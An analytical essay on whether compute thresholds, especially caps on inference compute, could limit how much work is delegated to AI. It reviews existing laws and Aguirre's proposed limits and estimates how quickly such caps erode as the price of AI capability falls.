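# Falling inference costs and compute thresholds for limiting delegation to AI

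## Compute thresholds and the proposal to limit delegation with them

AI systems run on specialised chips, and the arithmetic those chips carry out is called "compute". Governments have begun to use compute as a measure when regulating AI. A compute threshold is an amount or rate of computation above which a rule applies, and a cap is a threshold that nobody may exceed. Most thresholds so far identify AI models that regulators should examine more closely. A less developed idea is to use compute to limit delegation, which means handing an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise have carried out or made. Because AI work takes computation, a cap on computation also limits AI work, at least until engineers find ways to do the same work with less.

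Developers train a model once on large amounts of data, then run it repeatedly to do work, which is called inference. Training and inference both consist of very long sequences of arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers (a computer's version of scientific notation). One such operation is a FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number done each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

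The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 at that speed would take about 320 years to reach the threshold. Developers use tens of thousands of chips at once and finish in weeks. Analysts compare clusters built from different chips by converting their speeds to H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision, 10^18 FLOP/s is about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia rates the H100 about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a figure in H100-equivalents is ambiguous without the number format.

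Language models read and write text in tokens, which are about the length of a short word, and providers charge by the token. As a rule of thumb, processing one token takes two FLOP for each parameter the model uses (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). A model using 100 billion parameters therefore needs 2×10^11 FLOP per token and 2×10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token reply, which takes one H100 a fifth of a second at full speed.

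That is far less compute than a training run uses, but replies add up. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP will have used as much again on inference after 50 billion such replies, which a service with 500 million users who each ask ten questions a day would produce in ten days. The Institute for Law & AI article notes that cumulative inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude for widely used systems. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a training-to-inference compute ratio of about 1 to 4 and predicts that inference's share will grow.

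### Why limit delegation, and why with compute

Most AI regulation addresses dangerous models. The best-known argument for limiting delegation itself, made in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), is instead about institutions that come to need people less. Firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An institution that hands more of these roles to AI has less reason to answer to the people it used to depend on. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, and each handover may look sensible. Competition encourages the process. Critch and Russell (2023), quoted in that paper, describe companies that automate internally to move faster and then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies for the same reason.

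If this is the worry, the important factor is how much decision-making has passed to machines. A modest model that decides benefit claims for a whole country matters more than a highly capable one that nobody uses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that all such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and if progress stalled, delegation might stall too and there would be less need for a cap.

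Delegation is hard to measure directly. A regulator can't easily tell, for example, when a loan officer has started to click through whatever the model proposes. Compute is much easier to count, and *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) lists the properties that make it attractive to regulators. Developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins, and cloud providers can check the total without seeing inside the model. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold affects only a few rich companies, not universities or small firms.

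Heim was writing about training, though, and these properties only partly carry over to inference. A training run is one long, planned job, while inference requests arrive by the billions from a changing set of customers, so nobody knows next month's total in advance. An inspector can know capacity ahead of time, meaning which chips are in which building and how fast they can run. Limits on running AI therefore tend to be set in FLOP/s, while limits on training are set in FLOP.

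Heim also treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and would handle many of AI's effects on society with rules about particular uses. Delegation is a very clear example of an effect that depends on use. Capping it with a compute threshold would therefore go beyond what Heim, one of the main advocates of compute thresholds, claimed they could do.

### The thresholds in law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity, such as training compute, gets more scrutiny. The following rules fit this description as of December 2026.

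| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Cumulative training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110, models | Training compute | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
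| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | Capacity of one linked cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, including later fine-tuning | 10^26 operations | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute | 10^26 operations | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

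None of these thresholds limits how much compute a company may use, provided it does the paperwork and the testing. The two state laws also put their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (for New York's law, see "New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026).

All the model thresholds count training compute. Ansari (2026) compared the EU, US and British regimes in *Beyond Training* and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. (The British one is a code of practice without statutory force, with benchmarks close to the others.) The EU's cumulative total includes compute used before deployment for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but not compute used to run the model after deployment. Some duties continue after release, such as a developer's duty to report serious incidents, but training compute alone decides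 which models those duties cover, regardless of how much work a model does.

The revoked US order came closest to an exception, and Ansari's comparison leaves it out. Besides its threshold for models, the order had one for hardware, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives as 10^20 operations per second together with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. The order specified capacity "for training AI", so inference was not its target. But a cluster that can train models can also serve customers, so a rule based on installed chips would also have covered large inference sites.

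Ansari worries about the gap mostly because it lets capable models through. Developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute at inference, where the model samples many answers or reasons at greater length. In Ansari's illustration, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, and perhaps 10^24 if it can compute for longer. The second model would sit a factor of ten below the EU line. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* addresses the same problem with a combined metric, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This metric would give a fairer estimate of a model's capability, but it would not measure how many tasks the model takes over, which is the more serious omission for someone who wants to limit delegation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would not trigger any of these laws' thresholds, even if it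 handled a billion decisions a day.

### Aguirre's limit on running AI

The closest proposal to a cap on running AI comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues for closing the "gates" to superintelligence. Its appendixes give an example with hard limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. A system that exceeds either limit would be illegal to train or deploy until an international agreement lifted the cap.

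A cluster running continuously at the inference limit would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to complete the largest run the training limit allows. Under the proposal, the United States would first ask companies to halt runs above the training limit and then require them to register any run above 10^25 FLOP. Makers of AI chips would have to build in controls so that any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needed regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would later take over the limits and could change them.

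A limit on "the compute used" needs a rule for what to count, and Aguirre supplies one. It starts from the compute causal graph of an output: every computation which, had it come out differently, could have changed that output. The graph runs back through the model's inference to its training and the preparation of its data. Where one of those inputs was itself the work of an AI model, it goes on through that model as well. It stops where a human has made a significant change to the input. Three quantities follow:

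- Training Compute is all the computation in the graph of a neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning. (For a model trained on another model's outputs, the larger model's training counts too.)
- Output Compute is all the computation in the graph of one output, with the Training Compute of every network involved.
- Inference Compute Rate applies to a series of outputs. It is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two.

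If successive outputs at times t1 and t2 have Output Compute C1 and C2, the rate is (C2 − C1) / (t2 − t1). Both C1 and C2 include the compute used to train the model, so it cancels out. For example, a model that uses 10^18 FLOP over ten seconds to get from one answer to the next has a rate of 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the limit.

At a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, a model that uses 2×10^11 FLOP per token could generate 500 million tokens a second. That is half a million 1,000-token replies every second, or about 43 billion a day, roughly five for each person alive. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, and hard tasks need far more than one reply, but a single installation at the limit could still take over a great deal of work.

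The limit applies to one system at a time. An Inference Compute Rate is defined for a series of outputs, and one customer's answer is not normally part of the causal graph of another's. On a strict reading, a data centre that serves a million unrelated conversations therefore has a million small rates, none of them near the limit. For a network that runs at a steady pace, Aguirre suggests a coarser approximation, the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. By that measure, the data centre counts as one system. But a company could still build twenty clusters at half the limit each, and a country could hold hundreds, because the scheme does not add clusters together.

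Aguirre's scheme does not limit the total computation of a company or a country because it was not meant to limit delegation. The main essay, Keep the Future Human, presents the pair of limits as a way to prevent runaway superintelligence, and the speed limit on a single system guards against one that thinks too fast for anyone to supervise. Someone who wanted to limit delegation could use Aguirre's unit and accounting, but would have to add a limit on the total.

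One part of the definitions, the rule for where the graph stops, does bear directly on delegation. If one AI agent writes a draft, a second revises it and a third sends it out, the graph of the final message includes all three. If a person substantially rewrites the draft partway through, the count starts again. Output Compute therefore roughly tracks how much computation has accumulated since a person last contributed substantially, which is close to what a critic of delegation cares about.

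However, the quantity as defined would barely change during unsupervised agent work, because it includes the compute used to train the model. Ten million tokens of such work at 2×10^11 FLOP per token use 2×10^18 FLOP, one fifty-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A usable version would have to exclude training compute. It would also need a test for what makes a human change "significant", since a clerk who approves a thousand drafts an hour could otherwise reset the count with each approval.

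### Bills and drafts

No known law, bill or treaty draft sets an inference threshold to limit delegation. The US bills that use a compute figure mostly follow the pattern of existing laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no figure for inference. An earlier Senate bill would require federal testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do rather than by a compute figure, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement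 to Mandatory Access*.

Another Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes certain protections, including policies to prevent job losses from AI. It covers sites used for the "development or operation" of models at scale, which includes inference. It also covers any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either very dense server racks or liquid cooling. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and the cooling, 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 H100s, or a seventh of Aguirre's inference limit. Of all these bills, its purpose is the closest to limiting delegation. But it would not limit how heavily existing sites are used, and it sets its threshold in electrical power, which yields more computation with each generation of chips.

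Proposals made for other purposes would also affect inference. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would apply tradable allowances, which are used to control pollution, to AI in order to reward efficiency. That goal conflicts with limiting delegation, because a more efficient model can do more work under a fixed allowance. By contrast, Article VIII of a draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research that makes AI cheaper to develop or use.

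The closest match in any legislature is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026. A month earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the act would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies may devote to such work. It would also make them wait before using a new model internally to train others, and a state office would review both limits every quarter.

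Using models to do AI research in place of human researchers is delegation, so this would be a compute cap on delegated work, though only in one occupation and at five firms. Its sponsors want to keep control of the technology itself and are not addressing the wider drift of institutions away from the people they serve. Because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubles its computing power would be allowed twice as much self-improvement work.

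## How much work a fixed cap allows as efficiency rises

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is a fixed number, but the work that a cluster can do at that limit grows as engineers find ways to complete the same task with fewer operations. A simple formula connects the two:

work per second = cap × share of the cap in use ÷ compute per task

Compute per task is the number of FLOP needed to complete one task to a stated standard, such as fixing a software bug so that a given set of tests passes. The formula includes the share in use because chips rarely reach their rated speed. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and most services have hours of low demand.

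Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through a job in many steps using software tools, processes ten million tokens per task. At 2×10^11 FLOP per token, each task takes 2×10^18 FLOP. A cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s that achieves 30% of its rated speed can finish 15 of these tasks a second, or about 1.3 million a day.

Suppose compute per task falls by a constant factor g every year. This factor is the cap's erosion rate. After t years a task needs 1/g^t of the original compute, so the same cap permits g^t times as much work. To hold the permitted work constant, a regulator has to lower the cap from its starting value C0 to C0 ÷ g^t. An unchanged cap permits ten times the original work after ln 10 ÷ ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

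At 8-bit precision, 10^20 FLOP/s is about 50,000 H100s. If g is 3, a fixed cap allows ten times as much work after 2.1 years and 81 times as much after four, which raises the 1.3 million tasks a day to 105 million. To keep the figure at 1.3 million, the regulator would have to lower the cap over those four years to about 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s, or some 600 H100s.

The value of 3 is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it:

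| Erosion rate g | Years until the cap is ten times too loose | Work permitted after four years | Cap that would hold work constant, in H100s (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 5 times | 9,900 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 16 times | 3,100 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 81 times | 600 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 625 times | 80 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10,000 times | 5 |

Errors in g compound in the same way. If a regulator plans for a g of 2 and the true value is 3, the cap will be about five times too loose after four years, even if every planned reduction happens on schedule.

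Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, 50,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, which takes a large building and a grid connection that the local utility knows about. With g at 3, 600 H100s could do the same work four years later, drawing less than one megawatt and fitting in about 75 servers. The cap would by then have fallen almost to 10^18 FLOP/s, where Aguirre's remote-permission system starts to apply, and any further reduction would extend the cap to clusters that the system doesn't cover. If the rate held for ten years, the equivalent cap would be a single H100.

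According to Ansari, developers can now fit capabilities that used to need cloud-scale compute into small models that run on consumer hardware, which moves the work away from the few companies that a regulator can inspect. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have already made control through those companies partly obsolete. Ansari also cites Mueller's work on how the combined compute of many small deployments can rival a concentrated frontier deployment. So a cap that applies only above a certain cluster size may miss a growing share of total compute even if the regulator keeps lowering it.

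### Demand and mixed workloads

The formula gives the most work that a cap permits, and actual delegation may be lower. If customers want only 500,000 tasks a day, a cap that permits 1.3 million does not restrict them. If they want 10 million, the cap restricts them at first, but with g at 3 it stops doing so in a little under two years. After that, demand alone determines how much work people delegate, and further efficiency gains increase delegation only if they raise demand by making AI cheaper.

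The formula also assumes a single kind of task, whereas real workloads mix tasks whose compute falls at different speeds. Suppose a company spends half its capped compute on customer emails, where compute per task falls tenfold a year, and half on legal research, where it falls by a factor of 1.5 a year. If the company keeps splitting its compute equally, after two years it can answer 100 times as many emails and do 2.25 times as much research. But if each email leads to a fixed amount of research, the two must grow together, and the company can do only about 4.4 times as much of both.

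A simple average of the two rates gives neither answer. The first case probably matters more for limiting delegation, because companies tend to hand over work once AI can do it cheaply. A regulator who based g on the hardest tasks would underestimate how quickly companies delegate routine decisions to AI.

Both calculations also hold the standard of each task fixed. In practice, companies may use part of the saving for harder tasks that need more compute, so the number of tasks would grow more slowly.

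### The erosion rate depends on what the cap counts

A cap can limit operations, chips, electricity, tokens or money, and the erosion rate differs for each. For a rough comparison, suppose that every year:

- software cuts the operations per task to a third;
- operators get 1.5 times as much useful work out of each unit of rated speed;
- new chips are 1.5 times as fast, and 1.5 times as fast per watt and per dollar;
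- tokens per task fall by a factor of 1.5;
- falling profit margins cut prices by a further factor of 1.2.

These are assumptions chosen to make the differences visible, and none of them is a measurement.

| What the cap counts | What loosens it | Erosion rate under these assumptions | Work permitted after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | Software | 3 | 9 times |
| Rated speed of installed chips | Software, better use of each chip | 4.5 | 20 times |
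| Number of chips, or megawatts | Software, better use, faster or more power-efficient chips | 6.8 | 46 times |
| Tokens | Fewer and more useful tokens per task | 1.5 | 2.3 times |
| Spending on AI services | Software, better use, cheaper chips, falling margins | 8.1 | 66 times |

The first two rows are easy to confuse, and Aguirre's proposal contains both. Its exact definition of Inference Compute Rate counts the compute that goes into the next output, which belongs in the first row. Its approximation is the total speed of the cluster, which belongs in the second. An inspector can check rated speed from a list of installed chips, but rated speed doesn't change when the operator becomes able to use more of it.

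These improvements have recently been large. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li uses an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which rates chips on their memory and the links between them as well as on arithmetic speed. By this index, the capacity of the chips that companies have bought to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated speed could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. An operator under a cap on rated FLOP/s could get some of this gain by replacing old chips with new ones that have the same total rating.

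This part of the erosion can't continue forever, because a cluster can't use more than 100% of its rated speed. One that starts at 30% and improves by a factor of 1.5 a year reaches that limit in about three years. Margins have a floor too, since providers can't sell below cost indefinitely. Any limit on software gains is harder to calculate.

A cap on the number of chips allows more computing power as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful. The average chip was worth about 2.1 H100s in the second quarter and about 2.5 in the third, so a cap of 50,000 chips would have allowed about 100,000 H100-equivalents with the earlier mix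 and 125,000 with the later one.

Cheaper operations don't loosen a token cap at all, which makes it look attractive in the table, but tokens vary greatly in how much work they represent. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Most of the agents' tokens were text the model had already read. An agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and providers store the intermediate results in memory (a cache) so the chips don't have to repeat the arithmetic. A reread token therefore takes much less computation than a new one.

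A cap on raw tokens would treat the two alike. It would restrict agents with long histories most, even when they use little compute, and an agent could do more work under the same cap by carrying a shorter history. It would also count a token from a very large model the same as one from a small model, so companies would have a reason to use the largest model they could afford. Providers could also redesign their tokens so that each covered more text.

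Weighting the tokens would fix part of this. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report cached tokens and reasoning tokens (text a model produces while working out its answer) separately from ordinary ones. They also limit how fast each customer can use their models. Anthropic, for example, allows customers on its lowest paid tier 30,000 input tokens a minute. A regulator could therefore build a token cap on existing billing systems. But none of the four reports the energy used by a request, so a cap in megawatts would have to rely on the building's electricity meter.

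Billing records come from the provider, though, and Ansari judges none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a state determined to evade the rules. Users can also spread requests over many accounts, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no billing record.

The most common mistake with these units is to apply a fall in prices to a cap on FLOP. The price of an AI task has three components:

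price per task = operations per task × cost per operation × markup

Only the fall in operations per task changes how much work a FLOP cap allows. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Roodman and Emberson found the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Suppose a regulator lowers a FLOP cap at that rate while operations per task fall only threefold a year. After two years the cap will be 169 times lower, when a ninefold cut would have kept the allowed work constant, so companies will be able to do about a nineteenth of the work the regulator meant to allow. If the regulator instead lowers a spending cap only threefold a year while costs fall 13-fold, the cap will allow about 19 times too much work after two years.

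To estimate the software gain from the fall in price, the regulator has to divide out the other causes. Under the assumptions used for the table, a 13-fold fall in price includes a factor of 1.5 from cheaper chips, 1.5 from better use of them and 1.2 from lower margins, which leaves about 4.8 for software. The margin figure is the least certain because providers rarely publish margins for individual models. From outside, a price cut made to win customers looks the same as a real saving in compute.

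### From FLOP to workers

Few people can picture 10^20 FLOP/s, so converting a cap into a number of workers would make it easier to discuss. The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), published in October 2026. It starts from projected shipments, from 2025 to 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and the main bottleneck in making them. It uses these shipments to calculate how many chips manufacturers could build, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. It then multiplies that figure by the number of agents one such chip can run at once to get the total number of agents.

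An "agent" here is one session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, running continuously. Stewart estimates about 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models. Since an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, Stewart counts each one as 4.2 people working 40 hours, which makes 140 to 720 million full-time workers. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, according to the figure Li and Bye use.

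That figure counts hours and leaves out the quality of the work and its speed, which can be much higher than a person's. It also assumes that companies put all of the hardware to this use. Delays in building data centres could push the date back, and developers need many of the chips for training. For a separate estimate of revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. The same share would leave roughly 7 to 34 million agents, equivalent in hours to about 30 to 140 million full-time workers.

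The choice of model changes the answer far more. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Those 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers, which is about the world's population. This 30- to 60-fold difference equals three to four years of erosion if g is 3. DeepSeek's model is less capable, so its agents can't do everything the Fable agents can. But the larger figure already applies to any job that the cheaper model does well enough. That probably includes much of the routine office work that a cap on delegation might target.

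The estimate converts only roughly into a FLOP cap, because it starts from memory and measured performance on particular chips. An agent that processes 50 new tokens a second at 2×10^11 FLOP each uses 10^13 FLOP/s. A cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s and running at 30% of that speed could support three million agents, which would work as many hours as about 12.6 million full-time workers.

Starting from the computing power of the human brain gives a very different number. One common estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, which makes the whole cap equivalent to 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) found a similar discrepancy. Its estimate based on brain computing power gave OpenAI around 100,000 digital workers, about 500 times fewer than its main method did. At a g of 3, closing that gap would take almost six years of progress.

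So estimates of how many workers a given cap equals deserve little confidence. Estimates of how that number grows over time are more reliable, because the conversion factor cancels out. If g is 3, the cap is worth 81 times as many workers after four years, whether it was worth 100,000 or 12 million in its first year.

The capacity to run agents also doesn't determine how much work people will delegate to them. Li and Bye say that the main uncertainty is whether demand will grow fast enough to use all these agents. People have already begun to delegate work to AI. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. That figure doesn't measure how much of their work they hand over.

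### Speed limits and copies

The formula so far treats the cap as a limit on all the AI work in question. Aguirre's limit applies to each system separately, which adds another term:

total work per second = number of systems × cap per system × share in use ÷ compute per task

The proposal does not limit the number of clusters. Broadcom alone shipped two million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about 40 clusters at the limit.

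Limiting how fast each copy of a model runs has the same weakness. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of AI development by a group of forecasters, expects a leading company to be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. If a law slowed each copy to human speed, the same chips could run something like 50 million copies. People could more easily follow what each copy was doing, but the amount of work would be about the same. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an estimate that OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second. AI 2027 equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, so those copies would have run at about human speed, and a limit set there would have allowed all 300,000.

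Aguirre's definition of Inference Compute Rate is more careful than a plain speed limit, since it follows the causal links between computations. To test it, take 100 million agents that each use 10^13 FLOP/s. Together they use 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the limit. Whether they break the rule depends on how the company connects them:

- If each agent serves a different client and never sees the others' work, each has its own rate, a ten-millionth of the limit, and all 100 million are legal.
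- If the agents read and build on one another's reports, the computation of one becomes part of the causal graph of the next. The combined rate can then reach 10^21 FLOP/s, which is illegal.
- If a person substantially rewrites each report before another agent reads it, the graph stops at that person, and the same agents are legal again.

Keep the Future Human leans towards counting computations together. If one computation comes before another and could physically have influenced it, the operator needs a clear reason to treat them as independent. Computations for different clients on shared chips might seem to count together under this rule, but cloud companies already keep their customers' data apart for privacy, which would probably be reason enough to count them separately.

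These results make sense for Aguirre's purpose, because a hundred million agents might behave like a single very fast mind if they built on one another's work, but would not if they worked separately. For delegation, unconnected agents may be the worst of the three arrangements. A hundred million of them, each deciding loans, benefits or job applications, would take over many decisions with nobody rewriting anything, and the rule would not apply to them.

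Aguirre's proposed international agency could lower the limit to offset better algorithms, but this would not restrict the number of systems. If chip capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as in Li's figures, and software cuts the compute needed per task to a third each year, the total work possible under a fixed limit per system grows almost eightfold a year. Cutting the limit by two-thirds each year would not slow this growth, because companies could divide their chips among three times as many clusters. A cap on total compute across all clusters would prevent this, but it would require a register of every cluster, including small ones.

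## How fast the price of a given capability falls

How fast a compute cap erodes depends on how fast the compute needed per task falls. AI companies rarely publish how much compute their models use, but they do publish prices, so researchers track the fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score or completes a given task. Estimates of how fast this price falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Most of that spread comes from differences in what researchers priced and over which months. Only part of any fall in price weakens a cap on compute.

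### The cheapest way to reach a score

The 13-fold annual fall that Stewart reported comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which Epoch AI published in September 2026. Roodman used five benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score on each benchmark, he found the cheapest way to reach that score at successive dates since 2023, allowing any combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. The price of a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold).

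Prices also fall more slowly the longer ago a model first reached the score. They fall 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly between those two points, a newly reached level of performance becomes about 350 times cheaper in its first two years, then less than five times cheaper again in the third. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, suggest that one reason is that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology drive the price down.

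Roodman and Bye's main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. They estimate that an OpenAI model released on January 31, 2025 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the model OpenAI released that day was o3-mini, which is smaller and cheaper than the full o3 released in April. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) first records a price for o3-mini in February 2025, which fits this reading. The difference matters because a comparison starting from the full o3 would partly measure the switch from a large flagship model to a small one.

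Even so, the example is far from typical. The price fell 725-fold in 18 months, or about 80-fold a year. At the average rate, it would have fallen 47-fold in that time, to about 0.6 cents a question.

Benjamin Dichter found a similarly steep fall in *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro. He measured capability with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and records their prices. The index averages nine evaluations, with a third of the weight on multi-step agent tasks. A level of capability that cost $1.22 per benchmark task in February 2026 cost $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. Dichter puts the fall for a given level at about 30-fold over a full year.

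### Slower and faster estimates

In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025, revised March 2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found a slower fall of about five- to tenfold a year. They used archived Artificial Analysis pages to find the lowest price any provider listed for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded each model using on three benchmarks, which gave the cost of running each benchmark. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, AIME (competition mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs).

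They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation to the rest:

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so moving from 75% to 90% counts as much as moving from 50% to 75%. β1 measures how much more a better score costs at a given date, and β2 measures how the cost of an unchanged score changes each year. On GPQA Diamond, β2 is about −1.67. Since e^1.67 is about 5.3, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, compared with 11.7-fold a year on AIME.

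SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three to a job that a company might delegate, but it has the weakest data. The estimated fall in price is 4.7-fold a year, based on only 13 data points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise.

The widest range of estimates comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski 2025), an Epoch AI analysis that other researchers usually cite under the name of its co-author Ben Cottier. The analysis found that the price of matching a given benchmark score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For each record score on six benchmarks, the team listed the models that successively became the cheapest to match it and fitted a line to the logarithm of their prices.

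GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 and cost $7.50 per million tokens. By December, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 matched that score for $0.12, a 62-fold fall in seven months. A line fitted to just four models puts the rate at about 900-fold a year, the fastest fall measured. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was among the slowest to fall. The cheapest model to match it cost $2.00 in March 2023 and $0.07 in October 2024, a 29-fold fall over 19 months.

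Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, got a much lower figure with a method economists use to adjust price indices for quality. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale and compared it with the listed price per token of every benchmarked model on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Other ways of handling measurement error and suspect benchmarks gave annual declines of 1.4- to 2.4-fold.

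| Source | Period | What it prices | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token, across all benchmarked models on sale | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 13-fold on average, 75-fold at first, 4.7-fold after two years |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | A benchmark task at a given capability | About 30-fold |
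| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A whole benchmark run at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Adamczewski | November 2021 to February 2025 | A token, from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated rate depends heavily on the length of the measured period. A trend that ends seven months after a model sets a record covers only the months when, by Roodman's estimate, prices fall fastest. Adamczewski's team found that their median annual price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when they removed all data from before January 2024, which shortened the trends. Converting a seven-month fall to an annual rate also assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same speed. Phi 4 already cost $0.12 per million tokens, so another fall of that size would have cut the price to $0.002.

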